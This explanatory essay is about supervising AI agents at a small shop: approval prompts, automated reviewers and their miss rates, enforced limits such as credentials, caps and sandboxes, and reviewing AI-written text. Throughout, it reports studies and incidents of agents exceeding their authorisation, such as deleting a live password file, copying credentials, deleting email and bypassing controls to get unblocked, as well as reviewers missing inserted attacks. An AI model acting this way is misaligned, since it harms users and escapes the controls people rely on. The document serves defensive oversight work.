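The second look reduces interruptions but misses more dangers. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 10,000 real calls by its staff and on 52 real cases of *overreach*, meaning an action outside the authority granted, whether or not it does harm. The quick check alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls and missed 6.6% of the overreach. With the second look, wrongful blocks fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%. That is only about nine of the 52 cases, so the true rate could be quite different.

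In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the code's shared history. The shop's instruction to "deal with this complaint" could lead to the same error.

### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic ran the experiment and sells the reviewer that performed best. The testers worked in a test environment, where none of their own files were at risk. Someone whose own customer database was at risk would probably read more carefully, so 13.6% may be too low for them. But an employee who approves requests every day for months has more time to get used to approving than a tester does in one session. The experiment is good evidence that routine approval can fail badly, though not of the exact rate in any particular office.

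The dangerous commands behind the 89% figure were also clear, easy cases. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested an earlier version of Claude Code's auto mode on 128 requests made deliberately difficult by leaving the target or the acceptable risk vague. It let through 81% of the actions it should have stopped. Machine Heart's account of the test, *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, attributes some of this to risky file edits that never reach the model.

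Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded them for harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for each action. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. But users chose their own settings, and people who do riskier work may prefer to approve each step, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't give the rate of harm across all sessions.

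Anthropic had least control over the test supplied by Apollo Research, an outside company. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which then gave the reviewer more information about its environment, such as whether a code repository was public. On a second set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the updated reviewer caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that this isn't the miss rate on real work, because the attacks were more malicious than anything the agent would do unprompted.

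Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the automated reviewer at Cursor, which makes a competing coding tool, blocks about 4% of the actions it checks, and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. Some business customers had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked. Unlike Anthropic's design, this reviewer can open a file to see what a script does before deciding whether to block it. During development, Gomes and McPeak ran the same cases repeatedly to find those where the decision varied, usually because the written policy was too vague. They give no catch rate, so their figures show that the reviewer seldom interrupts work but not what share of harmful actions it stops.

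Companies are adopting automated review faster than outsiders can test it. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), automated review is the default for new interactive sessions in Claude Code on every plan from version 2.1.283. Anthropic announced on 22 October 2026 that it would also become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. The company's published comparison covers only Claude Code, so it doesn't show how well the reviewer would judge an apology to a customer. Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

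### Everyday tasks and people outside software

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested action approval on people more like the shop's employee. In August 2026, 113 Americans who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 11 that the day's tasks required and seven that went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

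One group approved or refused every action and blocked 59.6% of the overreach. For a second group, an automated reviewer let some actions through and escalated the rest, which stopped 53.9% of the overreach. A third group wrote rules beforehand for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They could allow each kind of action, forbid it or have the assistant ask. Their rules stopped about 40% of the overreach (97 of 245 actions). All three groups let most of the required actions go ahead.

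The automated reviewer in the second group escalated all seven overreaching actions and three legitimate ones, but people then approved 46% of the overreach it sent them. Escalation therefore protects the shop only if the person reviewing the action rejects it. Automated review did save effort, since people answered 10 prompts instead of 18 and spent an average of 120 seconds on decisions instead of 142.

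The advance rules failed for a similar reason. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most of the decisions back to them during the day, and they then approved two-thirds of the overreach that came up. Every attempt to read private data in the simulation was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked all of it without stopping any useful work, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". They could not have known that in advance, and it was reasonable to want to keep the choice open. For the shop, though, an "ask" rule only postpones the decision to a busier time.

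The groups felt similarly in control, so the shop can't judge a permission system by how comfortable its staff are with it. The difference between advance rules and approving everything was statistically reliable, but the difference between advance rules and automated review was not reliable under a stricter test. Yan added participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment, and the results were similar without them.

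These results complicate Wang and colleagues' argument that people are indispensable because an instruction leaves out facts about the user's wishes that no model can supply. That is true of the shop, where only the owner can decide how generous to be, but people don't always decide the same way twice. Before the simulated day began, Yan asked participants about actions like those to come. In 56 cases, someone who had answered "never" later received a request for that kind of overreach, and in 24 of those cases they approved it. The study doesn't show whether they changed their minds for good reasons or clicked without thinking.

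Rules such as "never delete anything" also require software that identifies which tools delete things. Yan built a classifier for this and tested it separately, so its errors did not affect the participants. When Yan simulated a ban on each kind of action, the classifier missed 14% of the tools the ban should have covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to a person cut the missed share to 11% but raised the share of unnecessary interruptions to 7%. The classifier's answers varied between runs for half of a small set of difficult tools. It classifies a tool by its description and ignores the arguments of each call.

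### Why one study found 14% and the other 60%

The people who approved every action in Yan's experiment caught more than four times the share that Anthropic's testers did. Several differences between the studies could explain this.

Anthropic planted one dangerous command in a whole session, while seven of Yan's 18 actions were overreach. Someone who has just refused one request is more likely to look closely at the next, and Yan's participants had little time to fall into a habit of approving. Their only task was to supervise the assistant, whereas Anthropic's testers were busy with a coding task when the dangerous prompt appeared. Yan also described every action in plain language, such as "Permanently delete an old work timesheet", while Anthropic's testers had to recognise the danger in a computer command.

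The two studies also count different things as failures. Approving a clearly dangerous command is a mistake, but some of the overreach in Yan's study was arguably helpful. Among participants asked to approve every action, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, while no more than 36% allowed any of the other six overreaching actions. Excluding the call raises the share of overreaching actions they blocked from 60% to 68%, which further widens the gap between the studies.

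The two figures give a rough range for testing a decision, though neither is the shop's own catch rate. In the earlier example of the client email, a review cost $0.50 and a wrong email cost $500. At a catch rate of 13.6%, the review pays if more than one email in 136 is wrong, and at 59.6%, if more than one in 596 is. If the agent gets two in 100 wrong, the review pays at either rate. The conclusion about the production database also holds, because an engineer who caught 59.6% of the mistaken deletions would still leave an average loss of about $202 per request.

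### What goes wrong with approvals at work

The 290 file-damage reports show how approvals fail outside experiments. Zhong and colleagues found that problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the approval prompt gave too little information to judge the action. Some reports had both problems.

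A short command can hide its effect. "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the approval prompt doesn't show what the script will do. Long commands can be just as hard to interpret. Zhong and colleagues conclude that people start allowing everything when prompts are frequent and contain little useful information. If they are right, adding more prompts of the same kind would make matters worse.

The 105 cases are better evidence of how reviews fail than of how often they fail. They come from public reports, which people post when something has gone wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often reviewers prevent harm. An AI agent also did much of the labelling, which the researchers then checked.

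Salerno and colleagues held 18 interviews with practitioners and ran a survey in which 107 people answered the questions about permissions. Just under half said they read permission requests carefully. A third said they skimmed them, and a third said they had become less careful over time. About three-quarters said they paid more attention when a request involved writing or deleting files or gaining extra privileges. Slightly over half said they checked the result after the agent had finished. These answers are self-reported, so the share who read carefully may be smaller.

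The interviews also show that some inattention is deliberate. One developer with three hours to deliver work said he would read nothing, test the result and ship it. That may be reasonable for code, but not for a letter that could admit liability. Another developer refused several of the agent's requests, then found that it had continued a different way. He couldn't tell whether it was still respecting his refusals.

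### What an approval request has to show

Hossain and colleagues propose the first four items below, and their experiment gives some support for showing the facts they contain. The other two come from the practitioners' complaints and are still untested. For the mistaken refund, the employee would need to see:

- **The original instruction, word for word.** Here it is "deal with this complaint", with any limit the shop has set on refunds. He then doesn't have to remember what the agent was supposed to do.
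- **The exact action.** The request should name the customer, the account and the £400, taken from the tool call itself and not from the agent's description of it. If any of these change after he approves, the software should ask again.
- **The combined effect.** "The order shows two payments of £40. This would refund £400." The statement joins an earlier step to the present one and leaves the judgement to him.
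- **The evidence, including gaps.** He should be able to open the payment record from the request. If the agent never opened the refund policy, the request should state that too.
- **Whether he can undo it.** "You can cancel this until five o'clock. After that, the customer would have to return the money."
- **What a refusal covers.** He needs one button to refuse this payment and another to stop the agent from making any refund in this case, so that it doesn't try again by a different route.

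If the software misstates the combined effect, a confident sentence may persuade the employee to approve something he would otherwise have questioned. Hossain and colleagues did not test whether people notice false summaries, so he should check the payment record itself when the sum is large.

The shop also shouldn't treat a long run of approvals as permission to stop asking, because, as Salerno and colleagues point out, repeated approval may reflect tiredness or a deadline. Yan suggests that software could instead propose a narrow rule for the user to confirm, such as allowing messages to one familiar recipient while still asking about new ones.

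In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people took twice as long to read the request with the consequence statement as the short description, and they rated it considerably more demanding. At 33 seconds each, the employee's 40 client emails would take him 22 minutes a day. Adding the 200 archived messages would bring the total to more than two hours.

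## Limits enforced outside the model

A well-designed approval request does nothing if the agent never sends it. The shop could write "ask me before you refund anyone" in the agent's instructions, and the agent might comply for weeks. But if nothing outside the agent enforces that instruction, the agent can request a refund without asking and the money goes out. The instruction becomes a review point only when software holds the refund until the employee has decided.

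An *enforced limit* is a restriction that software or credentials impose regardless of what the model decides. But a written rule depends on the agent remembering it, applying it to the case at hand and putting it ahead of finishing the job.

Long jobs put the first of these at risk. A model can take in only so much text at once, so when the record of a job grows too long, the software replaces the older parts with a summary, which engineers call *compaction*. In February 2026, an agent told to wait for approval began deleting a Meta researcher's email, apparently after compaction had removed that instruction, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026).

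*The Missing Boundary* (2026) tested whether compaction itself causes the damage. Its agents worked from the full record, a summary that kept the limits on their authority, or a summary that left those limits out. No model lost control in the first two conditions, but the rate of lost control rose substantially in the third. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) also includes an inbox experiment and proposes, as a remedy, a program that extracts the user's constraints. Better summaries would help, but the shop's employee can't easily tell whether his rule is still in the summary the agent is using.

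### How often agents overstep

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured what agents do when only the instruction limits them. Each task in their benchmark, AuthorizationBench, includes the principal's instruction, the criteria for completing the job, and a list of actions the principal did not authorise. In one task, a user asks an agent to find out why a program won't compile and lets it consult an online forum. The agent reports the right fix, but it also posts sensitive code on the forum from the user's account. The benchmark records separately that the agent completed the task and that it overreached.

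The researchers started from 44 documented cases of overreach and expanded them into 286 tasks in ten areas, including office work, shopping and health care. The agent isn't shown which actions are forbidden. Its tools allow those actions, but it can always finish the job without them. A simulated user answers if the agent asks a question. The researchers ran every task with four models, each at low and high reasoning effort, in three agent frameworks (the software that connects a model to its tools), for a total of 6,864 runs.

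Agents overreached in 19.2% of runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, effort and framework. Three of the four models completed about 95% of the tasks, but competence didn't prevent overreach, which also occurred in 19.1% of all completed runs. More reasoning didn't reliably reduce it either. The rate was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. It changed by up to six percentage points in either direction for particular combinations, but none of those changes was statistically reliable.

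Each task contains some pressure to overstep. In some tasks the pressure is ordinary, such as a vague instruction, a forbidden shortcut, or an urgent item next to the one the user asked about. In others it is malicious and comes from a prompt injection. Across 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overreached in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure and 17.6% under malicious pressure. Filtering every prompt injection out of the shop's email would therefore leave much of the problem unsolved.

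These built-in temptations also make 19.2% a poor forecast. Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authorisation in one, but this holds only for tasks like theirs, which they derived from known failures. Much of the shop's work gives an agent no reason to overstep. But the benchmark counts only the forbidden actions on each list, so it misses any unlisted overreach. Its five-minute runs also can't show what happens over days.

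Agents that consulted the user before completing the task overreached in 14.0% of runs, and those that did not in 21.6%. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for model, framework, effort and subject, but it is still a correlation. Agents may ask more often when the boundary is easy to see, and they might have respected it without asking. The simulated user also has exact preferences and instructions to refuse every listed overreach, whereas the people in Yan's experiment approved almost half of the overreach that the automated reviewer sent them.

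How often the agents asked is more useful to the shop. They asked in 32% of runs overall, but in only 8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 46% for Claude Sonnet 5. If the shop lets the agent decide when to ask, switching models could unintentionally change how much review takes place.

### What spelling out the limits achieves

A natural response is to write better instructions. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with coding agents on harmless requests. In its leading example, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are junk, but another, which looks old, holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four products tested deleted that file.

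A pilot with 76 tasks compared two versions of each request that differed only in a passage stating what the agent had permission to do. Claude Code running GLM-4.6 never overreached with the passage, but its overreach rate was 17.1% without it. Removing the passage raised the rate for two other models by 12 and 17 percentage points.

Those effects are large, but the researchers had picked the pilot tasks by hand. In a probe of the full 500-task benchmark, which also varies the wording, files and distractions, stating the limits made a difference of only 2.6 points for the same product and model. Qu and colleagues treat the pilot figure as an upper bound. Writing the limits down is worth the few minutes it takes the shop, though someone who wants a folder tidied is unlikely to think of mentioning the one old file that matters.

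The choice of product seemed to make a bigger difference. Across about 7,500 runs, the same Claude Sonnet 4.6 model overreached in 27.7% of tasks inside Claude Code and in 1.1% inside OpenHands, a framework that the researchers describe as asking before it continues. An automatic check flagged the overreach. When a person re-examined 50 runs, about a quarter of the flags were wrong, all of them on one type of task.

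A second benchmark from largely the same group reversed the ranking. *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found overreach in 19.5% of 10,000 runs, and OpenHands had the highest rate of the four products. With Sonnet 4.6 it overreached in 42.8% of runs, compared with 19.6% for Claude Code. This benchmark also counted any unrequested change to the set of files, put extra pressure on the agent, and used more runs on the kinds of task that most often produced overreach. Its figures therefore show how often the researchers could provoke overreach, not how often it occurs in ordinary use. Still, a product whose rate rises from 1% to 43% when the test changes can't serve as the shop's limit. In AuthorizationBench, the averages for the three frameworks were less than two points apart.

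### What users report, and how they respond

Mittal and colleagues sorted 6,623 failures, reported by users in Reddit posts, into 23 categories. Taking a consequential action without asking made up 4.2% of the failures, and asking needlessly made up 1.2%. Several related categories were larger: ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%), departing from an agreed course (11.5%) and doing work outside the task (7.5%).

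These are shares of complaints, mostly from forums about coding and AI models, and don't measure how often agents fail. People may not bother to post about a needless question. When the researchers asked their 73 survey participants which failures they had experienced, the ranking was unrelated to the one on Reddit. The survey does suggest that people consider bypassing a security control much worse than asking needlessly. On a severity scale from 1 to 5, participants rated bypassing a control at 4.2 and needless asking at 1.9. The shop therefore has a reason to accept some unnecessary questions, up to the point where they cause approval fatigue.

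Participants' most common long-term remedy was changing the agent's instructions (36%). Those who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest changing its permissions, while those who had experienced one tended to rewrite the instructions or check more by hand. That is understandable, because anyone can add an instruction in a minute, while changing a permission may require the IT department. But a new instruction leaves the agent technically able to repeat the failure.

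### Six limits and their gaps

Lecture slides from UT Austin reduce a permission system to two questions: "What can it touch?" and "When must it ask?" The shop has to enforce its answers to both in software, which takes more than one mechanism.

The shop can start by giving the agent *an identity of its own*. If the agent logs in as an employee, it can do whatever that employee can, and the payment log records the agent's refunds under the employee's name. With a separate account, the shop can give the agent less access, see who did what, and suspend the agent without locking the employee out. A separate account doesn't prevent mistakes within the agent's permissions, so an agent allowed to issue refunds can still issue a wrong one.

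Official guidance is at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), from the American standards agency NIST, is a draft concept paper. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports that a practical guide would follow if the project goes ahead. Captain Compliance's *NIST’s Warning on Agentic AI*, a commentary on a later NIST post, points out that shared passwords and overly broad roles are old weaknesses that an agent's speed makes worse. The shop may therefore have to tidy up its staff accounts first.

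*Narrow, short-lived credentials* limit what the account can do and for how long. A credential is whatever proves to a system that the agent may use it, such as a password or a digital token. For each complaint, the shop could issue a credential that opens one customer's order, allows the agent to add a refund to the pending list and expires after an hour. The agent then can't delete the production database, however it interprets its instructions, because the database will reject the request. A thief who copies the token can reach only that order, and only until the token expires. The agent can still make mistakes within that scope, such as adding a refund for the wrong amount.

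The limit also fails if the agent can reach a broader credential. In one *SNARE* task, a user asks for help moving an old database to a new format, and the working folder contains a file with credentials for the live system. All four coding products, each tested with one model, opened the file and copied the credentials into their output. If the shop had given its agent a one-hour token but left the master password in a shared folder, the token would have protected very little.

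*Allow, ask and deny rules* enforce requirements such as "ask me first". In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, an allow rule lets a tool run without approval, an ask rule pauses for the user, and a deny rule blocks the tool. The program around the model applies these rules, and instructions to the model don't change what the program permits. It checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match.

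Because of this order, a call that matches an ask rule needs a person's approval even when a more specific allow rule covers it, according to a newer version of the same Anthropic documentation. In a system that worked this way, a rule to ask before every email would cancel an exception for emails to the shop's own staff, so the shop would have to write the ask rule for outside addresses only. Denying a whole tool removes it from the model's view, while denying one use of a tool leaves the rest available. Anthropic says a company can also add its own checking program, known as a hook, which can block a call but whose approval can't override a deny or ask rule.

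A rule blocks only the commands it matches. If it blocks the standard command for deleting files, the agent may run a script that deletes them another way. Agents bypassed a control to get unblocked in 1.3% of the complaints Mittal and colleagues studied, and one of the ordinary pressures in AuthorizationBench is that the permitted route takes more effort than the shortcut. Where it can, the shop should therefore block the result itself, for example by removing the agent's permission to delete files, and keep rules about particular commands as a second layer. An ask rule also lets through whatever the person approves, and in Anthropic's experiment people approved most of the dangerous commands.

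*An isolated workspace*, or sandbox, closes some of these side routes by limiting the agent to chosen files and network addresses. The University of Vermont compares sandboxing with permission rules in Claude Code. Permission rules apply before a tool runs. The operating system enforces the sandbox, which therefore also covers any further programs that a command starts. But the sandbox does not cover Claude Code's built-in tool for reading files, which needs a separate deny rule. Users can also widen the sandbox's read access, but they can't undo a deny rule that the organisation manages centrally.

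A sandbox does not protect what is inside it from the agent, so putting one around the untidy folder would not have saved the file of passwords stored there. Isolation also does not help with tools that are meant to reach outside the workspace. Once the shop connects its email account, the agent can send a confidential note to the wrong customer, however secure the workspace is.

*Caps on volume and spending* limit the total damage. Suppose the payment system refuses any refund above £50 from the agent and blocks further refunds once the day's total reaches £200. The mistaken £400 refund then fails, and mistaken refunds can't cost more than £200 a day. This puts a ceiling on *L* in the earlier calculation without anyone having to estimate how often the agent is wrong. Mistakes below the cap still go through, such as a £40 refund to the wrong customer. The daily cap must also apply to all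 sessions and copies of the agent combined, because four copies with separate caps could spend £800. Spending caps also don't limit the cost if the agent admits liability in writing.

Caps on running time and computing costs limit how much an agent can waste, which is a common problem. In the complaints Mittal and colleagues studied, the largest category, at 15.4%, was agents that kept running without making progress. Another 9.1% concerned agents that used far more resources than the task was worth. One user reported an agent that apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times. A limit of 20 minutes per task would have ended that run without anyone watching it, though it would also cut off the occasional task that needs half an hour.

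The last item is *a stop control that works outside the agent*. Typing "stop" into the chat only gives the agent another instruction, which it may not follow. SmarterArticles reports that the owner of the inbox in the February incident could not stop the deletions from her phone and had to run to her computer. The stop control suspends the agent's account and cancels its credentials, so other systems refuse its requests even if the program is still running. The shop should make sure that whoever is on duty can use the control from a phone, and should test it before it is needed.

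Stopping the agent does not reverse what it has already done, and may not cancel an email that another system has scheduled for later. Someone also has to notice the problem before they can stop the agent. If an employee takes five minutes to react, an agent that sends ten emails a minute will have sent 50, which is one reason to combine the stop control with a cap on volume.

### The delegation envelope

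The shop now has several mechanisms and needs one description of the limits they should enforce. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) proposes a *delegation envelope*, the set of actions an agent may take without asking because someone with authority has approved them in advance. The agent acts inside the envelope, asks at its edge, and must refuse or hand the matter to a person beyond it.

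Their example is an agent that rebooks an employee's trip after a meeting moves. It may act alone if the flight is domestic, the cabin class stays the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. Within those limits, it can reserve a seat and draft a message to the employee. It asks a person first if the increase is close to $200. It must not buy a ticket or change an international trip without approval.

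In symbols, the envelope is:

**D = { a ∈ A : S(a) ∧ E(a) ∧ M(a) ∧ I(a) }**

*A* is the set of all actions the agent could take, and *a* is one of them. The sign ∧ means "and", so an action belongs to the envelope *D* only if it meets all four conditions. Applied to the refund, they are:

- **S, the task.** The action is what the principal asked for: returning the second £40, as opposed to offering a voucher.
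- **E, the evidence.** The agent relied on acceptable sources, such as today's payment record and the current refund policy.
- **M, the method.** It followed the approved procedure and put the refund on the pending list.
- **I, the authority.** The shop allows this agent to make a refund of this size.

An agent can pay a customer the correct £40 refund and still fail one of the envelope's conditions, for example by working out the amount from last year's policy or by paying through an account it should not be using.

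The formula gives only a yes or no, so it has no borderline cases to refer to a person. To create them, the shop has to set a second, wider limit and refer whatever falls between the two. The table does this for three jobs, using the grades from the earlier list and illustrative refund amounts.

| Job | Inside: act | Edge: ask | Beyond: refuse | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | Up to £50, if the record shows a duplicate payment | £50 to £200, or no duplicate on record | Over £200, or to an account that did not make the payment | Checks in the payment system |
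| Email | Archive a message or draft a reply | Send a reply to a customer | Empty the bin | An ask rule on sending; an account that can't delete permanently |
| Servers | Read the error log or delete the test database | Restart the web server | Delete the production database | An ask rule on restarts; a credential that can delete only the test database |

Under these rules, the payment system refuses the £400 refund. A spending cap would miss a £40 refund to the wrong customer, but the rules send that refund to the employee because the customer's record shows no duplicate payment.

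Software can check an amount or an account number exactly, but some conditions are matters of judgement, such as whether a refund is what the customer meant. For these, Armesto and Kolb replace certainty with a probability. The agent may act alone only if

**P(all four conditions hold) ≥ α(R)**

where *R* is the severity of the action and *α* is the required confidence, which stays the same or rises as severity increases. They do not say how to set *α*, but the earlier break-even error rates suggest a starting point. For the client email that rate was 0.2%, so the agent should act alone only when it is at least 99.8% likely to be right. For the archived message, no error rate makes a review worth more than it costs, so the agent never needs to ask. This settles only whether to act or ask. An action whose failure the shop could not survive belongs beyond the envelope at any level of confidence.

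If the agent estimates the probability itself, the limit is no longer independent of the model, and an overconfident agent will approve its own actions. The shop should use exact checks wherever it can and use estimates only for actions with small, recoverable consequences.

Approved steps can also combine into something forbidden, as when the agent copied the invoice rows and then sent them to the auditor. Armesto and Kolb therefore add a condition on the whole sequence. In their example, a company lets one person draft payment instructions and approve payments, but not draft and approve the same payment. The shop might let its agent update a customer's bank details or issue a refund without approval, but require approval when it does both in one case.

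They also show that tightening a condition can only shrink the envelope of permitted actions. But adding a tool can create actions that nobody has graded, even if every existing rule stays in place, as happens if the shop connects its agent to the supplier's ordering system. Each new connection needs its own entry before the agent can use it.

The framework is a proposal without experimental results, and the paper leaves it to future tests to determine whether agents with explicit envelopes cause less harm. Both authors are executives at a company that develops AI systems of this kind. The framework is useful to the shop as a checklist of what a permission has to specify.

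### Cases that no rule foresaw

An obvious objection is that fixed rules can't anticipate context. A rule can compare two amounts, but it can't tell a gracious apology from an admission of liability. Even careful readers can disagree about where a boundary lies. In one AuthorizationBench task, the user wanted an AI agent to send some performance dates to a booking agent, and the AI agent also included the venue, the city and the ticket category. A human reviewer considered this overreach, while the AI judge classified it as harmless context. No rule the shop could write beforehand would settle such a case to everyone's satisfaction.

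Armesto and Kolb concede much of this. They note that some norms are unwritten or contested, and that too many requirements can make a system unusable or shift the work to reviewers. An envelope can also be so narrow that the agent asks about trivial, reversible actions, which would recreate the stream of routine prompts that makes people stop reading.

A fixed limit can be useful without taking context into account. The payment system can block a £400 refund that exceeds the limit, whether the agent misread a record, followed a planted instruction or reasoned its way into being too generous. Cases that need judgement should fall near the limit, where the employee or an automated reviewer can consider them. Both will sometimes make mistakes, so the outer limit should hold whatever they decide.

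These limits will sometimes block the right action. A customer who is owed £250 on a Saturday may have to wait until Monday. The shop can shorten such delays by letting a manager raise the limit for one case and a short time, provided the change happens in the payment system and the agent can't make it itself. A weekend's delay to a refund does little harm. But if the website fails at three in the morning, waiting for approval may lose the shop more orders than an unnecessary restart would, so the shop could let the agent restart the site once overnight without approval before the system wakes someone up.

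## Writing and publishing in someone's name

A payment system can stop a £400 refund by comparing the amount with a limit, but no test that simple will stop a report that cites a nonexistent book. Software can more easily control what the agent does with its text. Authority over writing divides into five steps, each of which gives the text more readers or more force.

| Step | What the agent can do | What a mistake does | Review |
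|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest text | Offer wording that a person copies or ignores | Nothing until someone uses it | None beyond that person's own reading |
| Edit a private draft | Change a file that one person uses | The owner restores an earlier version | None until the draft is finished |
| Edit a shared document | Change a file that colleagues read | A colleague may rely on it | Notify, or approve if people act on it at once |
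| Publish | Put the text in front of the public | Readers may copy it or act on it | A person approves the exact text |
| Sign or commit | Put a name to a contract, court filing or statement | It may create a legal duty | A person signs; the agent can't |

Suppose an agent drafts a product page that gives a kettle a three-year guarantee instead of a one-year guarantee. If an employee of the shop catches the mistake in the draft, they only have to change one word. Once the page is public, customers buy the kettle because of the guarantee, and a correction doesn't reach those who have already paid.

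The likely loss *L* is therefore close to zero in a draft and jumps at publication. Checking every edit would use up attention that the employee needs later. One review just before publication can catch mistakes from all the earlier edits, because those mistakes are still in the text. The shop can enforce this review by giving the agent an account that can edit pages but not publish them.

The earlier steps are usually safe to delegate because version history lets someone undo the damage, provided they notice it. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave 19 models real documents from 52 kinds of work and asked for an edit followed by its reverse, which should restore the original. For example, a model would split an accounting ledger into separate files and then merge them again. After 20 edits, three of the strongest models of early 2026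 had corrupted an average of 25% of the content. The damage came from a few severe errors, so reading a sample of paragraphs could miss it.

Newer models may do better, and few office documents are taken apart and reassembled ten times. Still, the shop should keep the last version a person read in full and compare the final text with it, because a comparison with yesterday's version won't show a paragraph that disappeared last week.

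### Drafts that take effect at once

Some shared documents work like instructions. If the warehouse packs parcels from a shared list, a wrong address can send a parcel to a stranger within the hour, and restoring the old list won't bring the parcel back. The shop should treat such a file as a publication. The agent can edit a copy, and a person can move the changes into the live list.

Records with legal force are another exception, because other people will treat them as evidence. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of three commercial tools that write up medical consultations. Two recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone calls, where no examination could have taken place. Of the 565 notes, 31.3% contained at least one verified failure. The figure falls to 24.8% when invented identity details and dates are excluded,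 since a real patient record would have supplied them. A later doctor may base treatment on such a note, so a clinician needs to check it before it enters the record.

A record can also be wrong because its words are not those of the person it is attributed to. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) relays a Guardian report about a police officer who gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of a mother's interviews. The officer asked it to write the most "tear-jerking" victim personal statement it could, to secure the highest sentence. The Court of Appeal left the offender's four-year sentence in place but said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way. Checking each fact against the transcript would not have solved the problem, because the court expects such a statement to be the victim's own account.

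### What the reviewer checks

Suppose the shop wants to publish a ten-page report on the safety of the kettles it sells. Whoever reviews it has several things to look for:

- Facts and sources: whether each source exists, supports the sentence that cites it and contains the words quoted from it.
- Confidential material, such as a supplier's private test results or the name of a customer who was burned. Comments and earlier edits left in the file count too.
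- Promises. "We will replace any faulty kettle" may commit the shop to an expense that the owner never approved.
- Voice. The owner's foreword can't claim "I tested every model myself" if she tested none.
- Missing facts, such as a recall of one of the kettles.

Automated reviewers have particular trouble noticing missing facts. Fox and colleagues compared pairs of clinical notes that differed by one error. Eight designs of AI reviewer gave the flawed note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing. Guessing would give 50%. Listing the facts in the conversation and looking for each one in the note worked better, but the more sensitive of two such methods still found only 36.9% of the notes with omissions. In a separate study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians caught omissions about as often as other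 errors. The shop can make a similar list by having someone who knows kettles write down what the report must contain before reading it.

Invented facts are also hard to spot, because a language model can write a false sentence as smoothly as a true one. Careless human writing often has spelling mistakes or half-finished references that make readers suspicious. The lawyer Damien Charlotin, who keeps a database of court cases involving AI-invented material, explains in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) that legal citations follow a fixed format, which a model can easily fill with an invented case. No lawyer knows every past case, so lawyers have to look a case up to find out whether it exists.

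The common ways of checking a text find different errors:

| Check | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole text | Contradictions, promises, private details, a false voice | A plausible source that doesn't exist |
| Check every citation | Invented, misdescribed and misquoted sources | Unsourced claims and missing facts |
| Check only the changes | Damage from the latest edits | Mistakes that were already there |

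A citation check has to cover what the source says as well as whether it exists. According to Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026), an analysis of 3,609 AI errors in American court cases found that 53% were invented citations, 26% misdescribed real cases and 20% were false quotations. A reviewer who only confirmed that each case was real would miss nearly half of these errors. Reviewers also need to open the source themselves rather than ask another AI tool. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found specialist legal research tools produced false material at rates of 17% to 33%.

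The shop needs all three checks for the kettle report, with the comparison of changes last. That comparison is quick, and it is the only check that covers edits made after the other two.

### Three failures and the missing review

In July 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte completed a review of a welfare-compliance system for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. The report cited books and articles that did not exist. The researcher who exposed the errors told Fortune (2025) that he knew "instantaneously" that one citation was false, because it credited a law professor with a book he had never heard of.

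Deloitte (2025) explained the cause in a letter to the government. At the end of the project, its team had used AI tools to shorten a case summary and to complete and format the citations. Staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. The chief executive later apologised, in Deloitte's letter of October 2025, that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

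A reviewer should have compared the finished footnotes with the source list after that last edit. The team had given the AI a complete list, so if that list was sound, the comparison would have exposed any additions. Formatting sounds too trivial to review, which may be why nobody did this thoroughly. CFO Dive reports that Deloitte refunded over A$97,000 on a contract of about A$440,000. Deloitte maintained that the errors did not affect its findings, but the department published a corrected report in October 2025 and replaced that version in February 2026, according to the web page for DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

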